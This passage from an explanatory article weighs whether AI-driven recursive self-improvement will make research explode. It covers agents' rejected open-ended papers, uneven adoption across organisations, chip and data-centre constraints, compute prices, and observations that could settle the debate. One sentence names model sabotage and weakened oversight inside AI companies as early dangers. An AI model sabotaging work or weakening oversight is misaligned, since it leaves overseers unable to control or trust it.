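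One group of researchers takes recursive self-improvement seriously but doubts that most tests measure it well, because AI is improving much faster on work that a computer can check than on open-ended work. When the group had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. The group plans to repeat the test with newer models.

Companies outside the AI industry provide evidence for the organisational part of the argument. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) writes that executives tell him a few teams of two or three people have become 10 to 100 times more productive, causing infighting and strain instead of a company-wide boom. He also reports that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis weeks after betting markets had put the proof in 2035. AI abilities can thus advance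 much faster than experts expect while most organisations barely keep up.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. A hospital that is slow to reorganise around AI doesn't delay an AI company's experiments, and the company can reorganise faster because its staff know the tools and its work happens on computers. Research could therefore accelerate sharply inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Then dangers that arise inside the companies, such as sabotage by models or weakened oversight, would come before many of the benefits.

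Slow adoption of AI could still slow research. If customers take years to make good use of AI, AI companies will earn less and buy fewer chips. Local opposition is already slowing data centre construction, and developers cancelled at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. How much this matters depends on whether companies can keep improving their software with the chips they already have.

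### Observations that would tell the views apart

The most direct test would be a period in which a company stopped adding chips and staff. If its models kept improving faster and faster, the loop would be sustaining itself. If progress slowed, the company had been relying on its growing inputs. A chip shortage could create such a test by accident. Companies could also run a smaller version by randomly varying how much AI labour and computing power research teams get. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

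Better company data would also improve the estimates above, which depend on how fast the cost of a fixed level of performance is falling and how much companies spend on people, experiments and AI researchers. Ord wants companies to report their generation times. One barrier to very fast growth would be weakening if these times fell from months to weeks, but the explosive version of the model would already have stopped applying if they stayed near three months.

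Outsiders can watch the price of computing power as an indicator. Todd expects it to rise towards the value of the work AI can do on a chip. Renting a leading chip cost about $2 an hour in the spring, and he estimated that one chip could run about ten AI workers. Rental prices had usually fallen about 30% a year but had just risen 30% in four months. A sustained rise would suggest that AI labour was becoming very valuable, though a chip shortage or a burst of investment could also push prices up.

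Kapoor and colleagues can use their repeated tests to check what their view predicts. The case for a lasting gap between checkable and open-ended work would weaken if agents began to produce open-ended research that expert reviewers accepted. If reviewers kept rejecting that research while scores on checkable tasks rose sharply, the growth-spurt explanation would become more plausible.

Rising growth rates alone would not show that an explosion was under way. Ord describes a measure that grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This is faster than exponential growth, but if the pattern continued, the measure would remain finite at every date. He concludes that no finite stretch of data can show whether a process will eventually explode.
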